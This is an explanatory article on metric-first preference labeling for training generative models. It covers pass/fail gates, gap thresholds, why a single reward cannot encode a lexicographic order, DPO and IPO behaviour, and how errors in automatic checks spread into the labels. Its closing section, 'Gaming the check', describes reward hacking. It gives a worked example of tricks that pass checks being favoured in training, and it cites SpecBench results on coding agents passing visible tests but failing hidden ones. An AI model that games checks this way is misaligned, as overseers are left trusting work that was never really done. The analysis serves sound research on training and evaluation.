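At least half the group always meets any one of the median-based limits, though fewer may meet all of them. Hard shapes therefore tend to produce some passes, whereas a fixed threshold might discard every attempt. The limits also tighten automatically as the model improves. But passing no longer guarantees a minimum quality, so if most of the 16 chairs lack a leg, a chair without a leg can pass.

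PostMesh also treats a failure as more serious than a low score. The winner is the passing mesh with the highest reward, which is a weighted sum of automatic measures. The other passing meshes get training weights that depend on how far their rewards fall below the winner's. If the winner scores 0.80 and two losers score 0.70 and 0.60, their weights are 0.5 and 1. A mesh that fails the gate gets a weight of 1 whatever its reward.

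Kwon's justification is that failing a gate is not a matter of degree. That is reasonable for an output that doesn't decode, but not for distance. A mesh at 1.16 times the median distance gets full weight as a loser, while one at 1.14 times might get half weight or not count as a loser at all. A relative threshold has the same problem with close calls as a fixed one.

Kwon tested many parts of the method, but not the gates. The main measure was the share of four-sided faces that line up in rings or long strips, and the full method scored 0.746. The other versions did worse:

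| Change to the method | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Remove the rewards for well-shaped four-sided faces, few slivers and regular corners | −0.201 |
| Remove the rewards for strips and well-shaped four-sided faces | −0.142 |
| Remove the reward for matching the input's depth | −0.097 |
| Remove the reward for matching the input's outline | −0.055 |
| Remove the penalties for fragments and stray pieces | −0.045 |
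| Train on the winners alone, without losers | −0.206 |

The last result suggests that the losers account for much of the improvement, but it doesn't show whether the important ones failed the gate or passed with a low reward. None of the tests changed the 1.15 limit or removed a gate.

The final comparison didn't involve people either, because Kwon considered a study with professional artists too expensive. The judge was the AI model Claude Opus 5.5. On 60 objects, Claude chose PostMesh over the original generator 80% of the time and over the strongest rival, Mesh Silksong, 62.5% of the time.

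### Calibrating a threshold on human judgments

Without a published sweep to go by, a developer can still check how well a metric predicts human choices at different thresholds. This requires a modest set of pairs that people have already labeled. The *ReFigBench* results can serve as an example. Adding up its groups gives the share of the 2,990 comparisons that the judge would decide under different gap rules, and how often it would match the person:

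| Smallest gap the judge may decide | Share decided by the judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference | 100% | 72% |
| 2 | 90% | 75% |
| 5 | 69% | 80% |
| 10 | 42% | 87% |

A developer who wants 80% agreement, the accuracy target used for the song generator LeVo, could require a gap of 5 and send the remaining 31% of pairs to people.

But a small calibration set can easily mislead. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a system with two AI judges and no human labelers. A cheap judge, JEV, outputs its confidence in each verdict. If that confidence is below a threshold, the system passes the case to GPT-6, a more expensive model that fills the role people have in a metric-first pipeline. The aim is to pass on as few cases as possible while staying within two percentage points of GPT-6's accuracy.

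On one calibration set of about 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, which seemed acceptable. Because two net errors in 100 give only a rough estimate, Li and colleagues calculated a one-sided 95% confidence limit of 4.3 points on the loss. They therefore raised the threshold to 0.95, which lost no points on the calibration set. With about 100 labels, using the confidence limit instead of the plain estimate reduced the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

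They also found that thresholds don't carry over well between tasks. On RewardBench, a collection of fairly ordinary preference pairs, JEV stayed within half a point of GPT-6 without any help. To come that close on HaluEval, which tests whether answers match the evidence, the system needed a threshold of 0.8 and sent 11% of cases to GPT-6. On JudgeBench, which has difficult questions with objectively correct answers, it needed a threshold of 0.99 and sent 90% of cases to GPT-6.

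Another approach is to let people say that they can't tell the difference. *CoVEBench* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this to test metrics for video editing. People looked at 60 pairs of edited videos and, for each quality that a metric was meant to capture, chose a winner or declared a tie. The researchers then set each metric's tie threshold so that it would produce ties about as often as people did. If people called 20% of the pairs ties, for example, the threshold would be the 20th percentile of the score differences, and any smaller difference would count as a tie. This makes metrics with very different scales comparable. Agreement with people ranged from 85% to 93%.

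Those figures may make the metrics look slightly better than they are, because the same human judgments set the thresholds and tested the metrics. Matching the number of ties also doesn't guarantee that the metric and the people call the same pairs ties. *CoVEBench* is an evaluation benchmark, so nobody trained a model on these labels, but a developer could still use the method to choose the gap for a gap rule. People would often be unable to tell which item in a close pair is better on the quality the metric measures, so it would make sense to ask them about a different quality.

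When the metric is replaced, the threshold has to be calibrated again. *UrgentMOS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that predict how listeners would rate recorded speech from 1 to 5. To turn ratings into preferences, it treated two recordings as tied if their scores differed by no more than 0.5. On a test set of recent synthetic speech, five older predictors then chose the right winner only 7% to 23% of the time, worse than random guessing at 30%. These predictors gave most of the high-quality recordings nearly the same score, so the threshold produced ties on a test set that had none. With the threshold at zero, the same five predictors were right 58% to 60% of the time.

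The best threshold differed between predictors. Wang and colleagues' own system, UrgentMOS, compares two recordings directly, so it needs no threshold on score differences. It also did better than the older predictors when each of them used its best possible threshold. High scores bunch together, which gives developers who use score differences another reason to recalibrate the threshold as a model improves. A threshold that once separated good recordings from bad ones may turn nearly every new pair into a tie.

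## What reward does a model learn from these labels?

A reward model trained on preference pairs must give each output a single number, and DPO does the same implicitly through the policy's probabilities. Metric-first labels apply two criteria in strict order, first the metric and then human judgment. A single number can express that order under a pass/fail rule, but not always under a gap rule, and not when people only break exact ties on a continuous metric. Even under a pass/fail rule, training can produce a reward that doesn't follow the rule used to make the labels.

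### When one score can express the order

With a pass/fail rule, this score ranks every output correctly:

r = M × pass + h

The reward is h + M × pass, where h is how much people like the output, pass is 1 if the output passes the gate and 0 if it fails, and M is a bonus for passing. Suppose h runs from 0 to 10. With M = 6, an attractive chair that fails (h = 9) gets a reward of 9, while a plain chair that passes (h = 2) gets only 8. If M is above 10, every chair that passes gets a higher reward than any chair that fails. Two passing chairs get the same bonus, so the one people like more gets the higher reward.

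Without a threshold, the more accurate chair always wins and people decide only exact ties. No bonus of M points per unit of accuracy is large enough to guarantee this. If an improvement of 0.001 has to outweigh 10 points of taste, M must exceed 10,000, but an improvement of 0.0001 could still be worth too little. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued score, however elaborate, can represent such an order, as *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) recounts.

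Lecture notes from Columbia University give a short proof. Suppose a score did exist. For each possible level of accuracy, imagine two chairs with that accuracy, one plain and one handsome. The handsome chair scores higher, so the two scores mark out an interval on the number line. At any higher level of accuracy, even the plain chair must outscore both of these, so the interval for that level lies entirely above theirs. The intervals therefore never overlap, so each contains a fraction that no other interval contains. But mathematicians can number the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and they can't do that with the real numbers. Since the levels of accuracy are real numbers, there are too few fractions for all of them, so the score can't exist.

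In principle, a reward can still put the metric ahead of human taste, because computers store only a limited number of digits. A distance between 0 and 1, rounded to four decimal places, can improve by at most 10,000 steps. If taste accounts for 10 points of the reward, a developer could make each step worth slightly more than 10, so that any improvement in distance outweighs taste. The reward would then span over 100,000 points, and an error of just 0.01% of that span in the reward model would be as large as the whole range of taste.

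Using two numbers is much easier than using one. Mandler describes a 1960 theory by the economist John Chipman that represents a preference as an ordered list of scores. The first score that differs between two options decides which is preferred. A list with accuracy first and h second represents the chair order exactly, but standard preference training allows only one number.

### How a gap rule produces cycles

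With only three outputs, a gap rule can produce preferences that no single score can represent. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example. In the version below, higher is better in both columns, and the metric decides only when its scores differ by more than 1.

| Output | Metric score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| X | −0.6 | 2 |
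| Y | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0.6 | −2 |

These labels can form a cycle that no single reward can fit. For example, X and Y differ by 0.6 on the metric, so a person decides and picks X. Y and Z also differ by 0.6, and the person picks Y. X and Z differ by 1.2, so the metric decides and Z wins. A single reward would have to satisfy r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X). The cycle occurs because the rule ignores the drop in metric score from Z to Y and from Y to X, but the two drops together exceed the gap at which the metric decides.

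If the three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives X, Y and Z the same reward, so it predicts every comparison at 50%, as it would with no labels. If the X–Z pair is rarer than the other two, X gets the highest reward, and if it is more common, Z does. The learned ranking therefore depends on how often the developer sampled each pair.

A pass/fail rule can't create a cycle of this kind, because M × pass + h ranks all the outputs. People's own choices can still be inconsistent.

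### Labels that never vary

The formula only needs M to exceed the range of h, but Bradley-Terry training can push M higher, because it fits the difference between two rewards to how often one output beats the other. If people choose carved chairs over plain ones 80% of the time, the best difference is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. A larger difference would lower the loss on the 80% of comparisons that the carved chair wins, but raise it by more on the other 20%.

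Metric-decided pairs have no such minority, because the passing output always wins. If the reward model can tell which outputs pass, a larger M always lowers the penalty. The table shows this for pairs whose outputs are equally appealing. The last column gives the ideal policy's pass rate for β = 1 and a starting pass rate of 30%, ignoring all differences in h.

| M | Predicted chance that the passing output wins | Penalty per pair | Pass rate after training |
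|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 30% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 54% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 79% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.010 | 98% |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 99.8% |

The pass rates follow from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty. That policy multiplies the original odds of passing by e^(M/β). A pass rate of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. With M = 4.6 and β = 1, the odds become about 43 to 1, a pass rate of 98%. With β = 0.1, an M of 0.46 would have the same effect.

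The penalty never reaches zero, so no value of M is best. M grows until something external stops it, such as a limit on reward size or the end of training. But under plain gradient descent, once M is large, each further increase of 2.3 takes about ten times as many steps as the one before. The final M therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training, and is a poor measure of how much anyone values passing.

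Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) analyze this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one output always beats another, Bradley-Terry requires an infinite difference in reward between them. The best policy then gives the loser a probability of zero, whatever the weight β on the KL penalty, because no finite penalty can offset an infinite difference in reward. The penalty has less effect as the labels become more consistent.

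They suggest that RLHF with a separate reward model is less affected by this in practice. Developers usually regularize the reward model, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO skips the reward model and loses that protection, although stopping early can help.

Their experiments were tiny. In one, a policy chose among three outputs, A, B and C, and the data contained one label for each pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged on always choosing A at every penalty strength they tried. They also report that if an output never wins, DPO drives its probability to zero. Under a pass/fail rule, failing outputs in the training data never win, because they appear only as losers of pairs the metric decided.

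An infinite M isn't necessarily bad. If the check is correct and the policy can recognize failures perfectly, an infinite M removes the failures, and h and the reference model determine the proportions among the outputs that pass. If 30% of outputs pass at the start, removing the failures alone produces a KL divergence of only log(1/0.3), or about 1.2.

Other features can look just as certain in a limited dataset. If every chair with armrests happened to pass and every chair without them happened to fail, DPO could increase the reward for armrests without limit. Human choices can also look unanimous by chance. When people prefer one output 80% of the time, three independent labels will all favor it 51% of the time, and a single label can never show disagreement. A model flexible enough to memorize individual pairs may then learn a mild preference as a certainty.

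### A bounded alternative to DPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a loss called Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) to keep the penalty effective. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the winner's and loser's log-probability ratios to the reference model widens. IPO sets a target of 1/(2β) for that gap and penalizes overshooting it. If two outputs start out equally likely and one always wins, DPO moves toward choosing the winner 100% of the time at any β, while IPO settles at 62% with β = 1 and at 99.3% with β = 0.1. The developer can therefore still use β to control how far the policy moves.

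*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as maximizing the probability that the policy's output beats one from a comparison distribution, minus a KL penalty. That probability can't exceed 1, which limits how much the policy can gain by passing the metric more often.

Passing can still take priority under this limit. Suppose the policy can set each output's probability freely, and the developer samples pairs from a prompt with pass rate p and drops pairs in which both outputs fail. The best IPO policy then places every passing output above every failing one by at least (1 − p)/(2β) on the same log scale. With β = 0.1, that margin is 3.5 at a pass rate of 30% but only 0.5 at 90%. A real network shares parameters between outputs and may not preserve such a small margin.

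IPO also does not prevent every kind of drift. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about chatbot answers, then tested them on unrelated commonsense and mathematics questions. Scores fell significantly after DPO and IPO, but not after the paper's own method, which adds a separate penalty for moving away from the reference model.

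### When the model can only guess what will pass

So far the learner could distinguish outputs that passed from those that failed, but often it can't. A reward model for code reads a program without running it, so it may detect a style that tends to pass without detecting whether this particular program does. Strict labels can then teach it to trade the likelihood of passing against the quality people judge.

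Here is a worked example with invented numbers. A language model writes cautious programs (A), which pass 80% of the time, and concise programs (B), which pass 60% of the time. Passing is independent, and when both pass, people prefer the concise program 90% of the time. The reward model can recognize only the style. For a pair with one program of each style, the outcomes are:

| Result at the gate | Chance | How often B wins |
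|---|---|---|
| Only A passes | 32% | Never |
| Only B passes | 12% | Always |
| Both pass | 48% | 90% of the time |
| Both fail | 8% | The developer discards the pair |

Concise programs (B) win 12% + 43.2% = 55.2% of all pairs, which is 60% of the 92% that the developer keeps. Bradley-Terry training therefore gives them a reward that is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even though they fail twice as often and every label followed the gate.

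The trained policy can exaggerate this. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the ratio of concise to cautious programs by 1.5^10, or about 58. If the policy wrote equal numbers of each before training, it would write concise programs about 98% of the time afterward, and its pass rate would fall from 70% to about 60%.

In general, let a and b be the chances that A and B pass, and let q be the chance that people prefer B when both pass. B's share of the kept pairs is:

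[b(1 − a) + qab] / (a + b − ab)

The numerator adds the pairs in which only B passes to the pairs in which both pass and people choose B. The denominator is the chance that at least one passes. Setting the share above one half and simplifying gives the condition for B to get the higher reward:

2q − 1 > 1/b − 1/a

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.42, so B comes out ahead if people prefer it more than 71% of the time. Other invented cases give different winners:

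| A passes | B passes | People prefer B when both pass | B's share of kept pairs | Style with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 90% | 60% | B |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | 44% | A |
| 80% | 40% | 90% | 42% | A |
| 20% | 15% | 90% | 46% | A |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 54% | B |

The left-hand side of the condition can't exceed 1, so if A passes 80% of the time and B passes less than about 44% of the time, A gets the higher reward however strongly people prefer B. Human preference counts for less when passing is rare, because few pairs reach a person. When passing is common, a mild preference is enough to outweigh a large difference in reliability. In the last row, B fails ten times as often as A and still gets the higher reward.

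Most reward models can detect some metric failures from the output alone, but not all. They penalize the failures they detect heavily and treat the rest as a risk that an attractive style can offset. The better a model detects failures, the closer its reward comes to the strict order in the labels, which puts the metric before human preference.

### What the pairs leave out

The kept pairs never compare two failures, and no person judges a failing output, so the labels leave part of the formula undetermined. If h rises by 2 for every failing output and M also rises by 2, every prediction about the kept pairs stays the same. The data therefore can't separate how bad it is to fail from how unattractive the failing outputs are.

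The labels don't show that a chair with three legs is better than a shapeless lump, because both simply lose to intact chairs. The reward model has to rank them by extrapolating from other comparisons. If people liked smooth surfaces on intact chairs, the model may score a smooth lump above a rough chair with one leg missing. How often each fault occurs can also matter, because training lowers a failure's reward each time it loses a comparison. A common but minor fault may therefore end up with a lower reward than a rare, severe one.

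This matters most on hard prompts. If all eight of a policy's answers to such a prompt fail, reinforcement learning still favors the ones that the reward model scores highest. DPO doesn't score new outputs during training, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that its implicit reward is poorly calibrated for outputs to which the reference model gives a very low probability, and undefined where that probability is zero.

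The metric could fill in some of the missing comparisons without extra human labeling. It could rank a chair with a Chamfer distance of 0.15 above one with 0.30, even though both fail a threshold of 0.1. A single score could still express the whole order, since people wouldn't rank the failures. The score could fall steadily with distance for failing chairs and equal h plus a bonus for passing ones. The developer would have to accept training pairs in which the winner is a broken chair.

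A filter rule leaves out even more, since its labels contain no information about M at all.

### Fitting two rewards instead of one

Hüyük and colleagues tried to recover both criteria from the labels. Their method, Lexicographically-Ordered Reward Inference (LORI), fits several rewards in order of priority. With two rewards, the chance that A beats B is:

P(A clearly better on r₁) + P(no clear difference on r₁) × P(A clearly better on r₂)

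The method softens the gap rule by setting the probability that A is clearly better than B on r₁ to sigmoid(r₁(A) − r₁(B) − ε₁), where ε₁ is the gap needed to matter. The second reward, r₂, works the same way with its own gap, ε₂. The method learns the rewards, their order and the gap sizes together. With one reward and a gap of zero, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

The LORI paper compares its method with T-REX, which fits a single reward to preferences, on simulated cancer treatment. At each of 20 steps, a simulated clinician either gave or withheld a treatment that shrinks the tumor but also lowers the patient's white blood cell count. The aim was to keep the average count above five and, subject to that, make the tumor as small as possible. A program generated 1,000 treatment histories and, in place of a human expert, labeled 1,000 pairs according to these priorities, with some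 random error.

The researchers ran the experiment five times and tested each model on 1,000 new pairs:

| Method | Correct predictions | Error in predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| T-REX, one reward | 89.1% ± 0.61 | 0.214 ± 0.007 |
| LORI, two ordered rewards | 92.4% ± 2.71 | 0.103 ± 0.089 |

LORI's average is 3.3 points higher, but its results varied much more between runs. Each of LORI's rewards could also level off above a learned threshold, as the true goal does, while T-REX could use only a weighted sum of tumor size and cell count. A single reward that could also level off might have closed some of the gap, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of having two rewards.

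The researchers also trained treatment policies on the learned rewards. Under the simulated preferences, LORI's policy beat the clinicians' original one 71.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for T-REX's policy and 75.1% for the best possible policy. In a direct comparison, LORI's policy beat T-REX's 68.9% of the time, with an error of 15 points. When the researchers changed the true goal to a single weighted sum, LORI's extra reward made no measurable difference to how accurately it predicted preferences, at 96.9% compared with 97.0% for T-REX.

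The other example used real decisions about liver transplants in the United States. It covered 4,070 patients on the waiting list in 2019 and about 2.45 million comparisons between the patient who received an organ and others who could have. The models used estimates of each patient's need, which is higher when the patient would die sooner without a transplant, and benefit, the number of extra days of life a transplant would provide.

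In the reward learned with T-REX, one day of need always counted as much as about 1.6 days of benefit, so a large enough benefit could outweigh any difference in need. The reward learned with LORI gave need priority. Benefit could make up for small differences in need, but almost no amount of benefit could make up for a difference of more than 65 days. This priority fits the system, which offers organs according to how sick patients are. Clinicians may then decline an offer to wait for a better match.

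The liver result shows how a single reward can hide a priority among criteria by representing it as an average trade-off between them. LORI is most useful when nobody has written the priorities down. Developers of a metric-first pipeline already know which criterion comes first and can compute it, so they don't need to infer that criterion from labels.

### Keeping the objectives separate during training

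Developers can instead keep the metric and the human reward separate and combine them only when updating the policy. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) describes an early version of this idea. Its example is a hungry donkey between two plates of food. If the donkey walks to one plate, someone may steal the other, but if it never moves, it starves. Its first priority is to eat enough to survive, and its second is to lose as few plates as possible. The method doesn't count food beyond the amount needed for survival, so all plans that provide enough are tied, and the method chooses the one that loses the fewest plates. The limit on food plays the same role as a gate's threshold.

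*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the approach to modern algorithms. One family of algorithms estimates the long-term value of each action separately for every reward. It then keeps those within a small tolerance of the best on the most important reward and chooses among them using the next reward. Another family first improves the policy on the main reward, then on the next, with updates designed to keep the main reward from falling.

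This second family also addresses the endless growth of M, which Bradley-Terry training on metric-decided pairs does nothing to reverse. At every step it combines the rewards in a weighted sum, adjusting the weights as training proceeds. If the main reward falls below the level it had already reached, its weight rises, and once the reward recovers, the weight can fall again.

The guarantees for the action-value methods are proven only for a finite number of situations and actions. The proof also requires a tolerance smaller than any difference between the values of two actions, and developers usually can't know in advance how small that is. The algorithms aim for a safe final policy but don't guarantee safe behavior during training.

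Results in three simulated environments were mixed. On a pole-balancing task, the lexicographic methods learned to stay mostly within the safe region. On a grid with dangerous squares, one of them was the safest method tested but earned no reward. At a busy road intersection, every method caused about as many collisions as a car acting at random, although they got better at reaching the destination. The paper calls this failing gracefully, but a developer may not want a system that improves on its second priority while its first remains unmet.

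A strict order also puts any gain in safety above everything else, however safe the policy already is. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) study versions with a threshold in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, and show that methods descended from the 1998 algorithm can fail on simple problems. In one maze, the main goal is to reach the exit and the secondary goal is to avoid bad squares. If the reward for reaching the exit shrinks with each step of delay, only the final move meets the threshold, so the agent ignores the bad squares on every earlier move. If the reward doesn't shrink, every move appears to meet the threshold, and the agent has no reason to reach the exit.

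The alternative adjusts the policy directly. It improves the main objective until that objective reaches its threshold, then works on the next. If an update for the second objective would harm the first, the algorithm looks for a direction that improves both, and stops if it can't find one. In tests on two mazes, 7 of 10 runs in one and 4 of 10 in the other produced policies that succeeded at least 90% of the time. These are small problems, very different from training a language model on human preferences.

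A developer could apply the same principle more simply by training a reward model only on human-decided pairs and running the automatic check on every output during reinforcement learning. The check would determine whether a program passed, so the reward model wouldn't have to guess from the program's style. Running the check throughout training can be slow, and this approach doesn't fit ordinary DPO, which learns from a fixed set of pairs.

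The developer would also have to choose a required pass rate. In the earlier programming example, a policy that can control only its style would write only cautious programs under a strict order, because these pass more often, 80% of the time. If the required pass rate were 70%, it could make half its programs concise, and at 60% it could make all of them concise. Ordinary preference training on the same labels also produces a mix of styles, but it doesn't let the developer set the pass rate.

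## What happens when the automatic check is wrong or can be gamed?

Putting the metric first gives its mistakes more weight, because people don't look at the pairs it decides and so can't correct them when the wrong output wins. If people chose first and the metric only broke ties, a faulty score would matter only when people had no preference.

A check can accept a bad output (a false pass) or reject a good one (a false fail). The damage depends on the other output in the pair. If a bad output passes and the other output does too, a person compares them and can reject the bad one. If the other output fails, the bad one wins automatically. A good output that fails loses if the other output passes, and if both fail, the pair is discarded.

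### From errors in the check to errors in the labels

Suppose half of a model's outputs are good, and the check makes random errors, passing 10% of bad outputs and failing 10% of good ones. Half of all outputs then pass, and 90% of those are good. The other half fail, and 90% of those are bad. When the metric decides a pair by preferring an output that passed to one that failed, the label is correct 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and reversed 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). In the remaining 18% of pairs, the outputs are both good or both bad, so the label records a difference that doesn't exist.

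The same check gives much worse labels when good outputs are rare or very common:

| Share of outputs that are good | Good beats bad | Good beats good | Bad beats bad | Bad beats good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.4% | 0.6% | 49.4% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 49.4% | 49.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

In the first row, 1,000 outputs include 100 good ones, of which 90 pass, and 900 bad ones, of which 90 also pass. Half the passing outputs are therefore bad, as are almost all the failing ones, so about half the labels rank a bad output that passed above a bad one that failed. In the last row, about half the labels penalize a good output that the check wrongly failed. If a developer keeps the same check while the model improves from 10% to 90% good outputs, the labels will get better and then worse again.

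Correct labels outnumber reversed ones by 81 to 1 in every row because the ratio, (1 − u)(1 − w)/(uw), doesn't depend on the share of good outputs. Here u is the false-pass rate and w is the false-fail rate. Only the number of labels comparing outputs of equal quality changes.

Real error rates can be higher. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports 8.5% false passes and 24% false fails for the tests in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Those figures come from an AI judge run by the maker of a rival benchmark. At those rates, if half the outputs were good, 71% of the labels decided by the metric would be right and 2% would be reversed.

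### Random errors and repeated ones

When the check's errors are random, its labels on pairs of equally good outputs waste data but mostly cancel out, because each output is as likely to win as to lose. Random errors also limit the bonus for passing, which can grow indefinitely when the check is perfect. In metric-decided pairs of a good and a bad output, the good one wins 81 times out of 82. A reward model that can recognize good outputs, but not the check's mistakes, would fit those pairs with a reward difference of log(81), or about 4.4.

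Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied how much error training can tolerate. They analyzed reinforcement learning in which a noisy check supplies the reward directly, with no preference pairs and no human judges. In their model, the direction of learning depends on a single number:

J = share of good outputs that pass − share of bad outputs that pass

If J is positive, bad outputs gradually die out, and noise only slows this down. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, the bad outputs take over. In an experiment that trained a small language model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy on new problems rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below.

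In a preference pair with one good output and one bad one, the chance that only the good one passes exceeds the chance that only the bad one passes by the same number, J. The check in the example has a J of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so training on its labels would still favor good outputs, but more slowly than training with an error-free check.

This is reassuring only if the errors are random. In the main analysis, every bad output has the same chance of passing, but a real check may miss one kind of fault every time. Suppose the Chamfer distance never detects thin cracks in a chair's surface. If 90% of good chairs pass and all cracked ones do, J for that fault is −0.1, even if it is 0.8 for bad chairs overall. Metric-decided labels then favor cracked chairs over sound ones. People can counter this bias only when both chairs pass and they notice the crack.

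### How well do metrics match people?

#### Descriptions of lectures

A blind student listening to a recorded lecture can't see what the lecturer is pointing at, so audio description briefly says aloud what is on the screen. In *AD4EDU*, Psychias and Gao (2026) compiled 45 rules for these descriptions, mostly from professional guidelines, and built an automatic judge that applies them.

The judge compares two descriptions in up to three stages, none of which involves people. First, the AI model GPT-5.5 gives each description an overall score, and the higher score wins. If the scores are equal, the description with the higher total across six categories wins. If those totals are also equal, a program picks the description whose wording is closer to a set of reference descriptions.

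Psychias and Gao tested it on 250 controlled pairs of factually equivalent descriptions. In each pair, one description broke a rule, and an answer was right if it favored the other one.

| Stages used | Pairs decided | Right when decided |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 72% | 88.3% |
| Overall score, then category total | 88% | 89.1% |
| All three | 99% | 85.4% |

Subtracting the earlier results shows that the last stage was right on about 15 of the 27 pairs it decided, little better than chance. A developer with a human labeler would do better to stop the automatic judge after two stages and send the remaining pairs to that person.

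Listeners didn't always prefer the description that followed the rules. Four blind or low-vision raters each compared 400 pairs, including the 250 controlled ones. Leaving out ties, the judge's overall score matched their choices 72.6%, 67.2%, 60.8% and 53.7% of the time. On the controlled pairs, the judge's category score matched 89.1% of the raters' choices when the broken rule was about naming what the lecturer was pointing at. When the rule was about length, it matched only 16.5%, because raters usually preferred the longer description and the rules penalize it.

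The raters heard each description on its own, so a long one never overlapped with the lecturer's speech. Under more realistic conditions, they might have cared more about length. They also agreed with each other on only 70.4% of comparisons for controlled pairs and 52.8% for pairs of ordinary generated descriptions. On the 57 pairs where all four raters agreed, every metric based on an AI judge matched their preference more than 87% of the time.

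A developer could still learn from these results which rules belong in a gate. Psychias and Gao suggest treating the rule about pointing as a possible hard requirement and leaving length to each user's preference. They present this as a hypothesis because it is based on four people.

#### Wireframes of buildings

In *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction*, Langerman, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared metrics with the choices of a larger group of judges. The judges were eleven professional 3D modelers, four computer-vision researchers and three people from outside the field. They saw pairs of wireframes, which represent a building as corners joined by straight edges, and chose the one that better matched the true wireframe. Most of them judged around 3,500 pairs.

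The judges agreed with each other about 80% of the time, with half credit when only one called a tie. When they saw the same pair again, they repeated their earlier choice 89.4% of the time. No metric can be expected to match individual judges much better than that.

Wireframe edit distance, which estimates how much work it would take to correct a wireframe by adding, deleting and moving its parts, did far worse. The version used to decide the winner of a public competition matched people's judgments only slightly more often than chance. Professional modelers said this was because their software lets them delete many stray edges at once or shift the whole model, so the metric's count of small repairs doesn't reflect the work they do.

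The researchers also gave each metric 17 tests of sensible behavior, such as whether two identical wireframes get a distance of zero. A version of Chamfer distance for edges matched human choices well but passed only 8 of the 17. It failed the test with identical wireframes, perhaps because it compares randomly sampled points. A metric can therefore match human choices on typical outputs but give odd scores on unusual ones, and training may make unusual outputs more common.

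#### Images with a familiar subject

*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests for a repeated error of this kind. One prompt calls for a pond scene with an animal in front of a single small branch. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The wrong image shows a cat, a more typical animal, but the branch is wrong. The researchers generated thousands of such pairs and had six people judge 900 of them.

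The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge favored the correct image. CLIPScore measures how closely an image matches a text, while PickScore and ImageReward were trained on human preferences.

| Judge | Animals | Objects | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91 | 82 | 86 |
| CLIPScore | 25 | 32 | 28 |
| PickScore | 32 | 31 | 34 |
| ImageReward | 52 | 62 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 54 | 51 |

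CLIPScore and PickScore usually favored the wrong image, so they did worse than random guessing, which would score 50%. Any threshold between the two scores in such a pair would produce a wrong label. GPT-5's result may understate how well it judged the images, because the researchers counted tied scores as failures.

Roy and colleagues built these pairs to expose one weakness, so the figures don't show how often the metrics err on ordinary prompts. They do show that the errors lean in one direction, so a gate based on CLIPScore could train an image generator to favor a familiar subject over a correct detail.

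### Gaming the check

Training adapts outputs to the check's weaknesses, because a model rewarded for passing will produce more of whatever passes, including outputs that satisfy the check without doing the task. The check decides first, so such an output is always preferred to a genuine attempt that fails.

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers to a set of hard prompts are real solutions, 5% are tricks that pass the check, and 85% fail the check. Out of 10,000 pairs, 850 contain a trick and a failed answer, and the trick wins every one without a person seeing it. Another 100 contain a trick and a real solution. Both pass, so a person decides. Even if people always spot the trick, tricks win 850 of these 950 comparisons, or 89%. In a further 25 pairs, both answers are tricks, and the person has to pick one.

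Because the automatic check decides first, the labels rank answers that trick it below real solutions but above genuine attempts that fail. On a prompt that the model can't solve, a trick is therefore the highest-ranked answer it can give. If 5% of its answers to that prompt are tricks and the rest are genuine attempts that fail, training with a reward bonus of 4.6 for passing and a KL penalty of β = 1 would raise the share of tricks to 84%.

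*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents pass tests without meeting the specification, using 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests for individual features and keep revising their programs until these passed. Hidden tests then used several features together, as the specification required. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. For Anthropic's agent Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organized its attempts.

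Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably reduce the gap. *SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking, where the agent improves its test score instead of doing the task. That is too broad, since an honest programmer can also write features that work separately but fail together. For a labeling pipeline, it hardly matters whether the fault came from hacking or an honest mistake, because the faulty program passes the automatic check either way.

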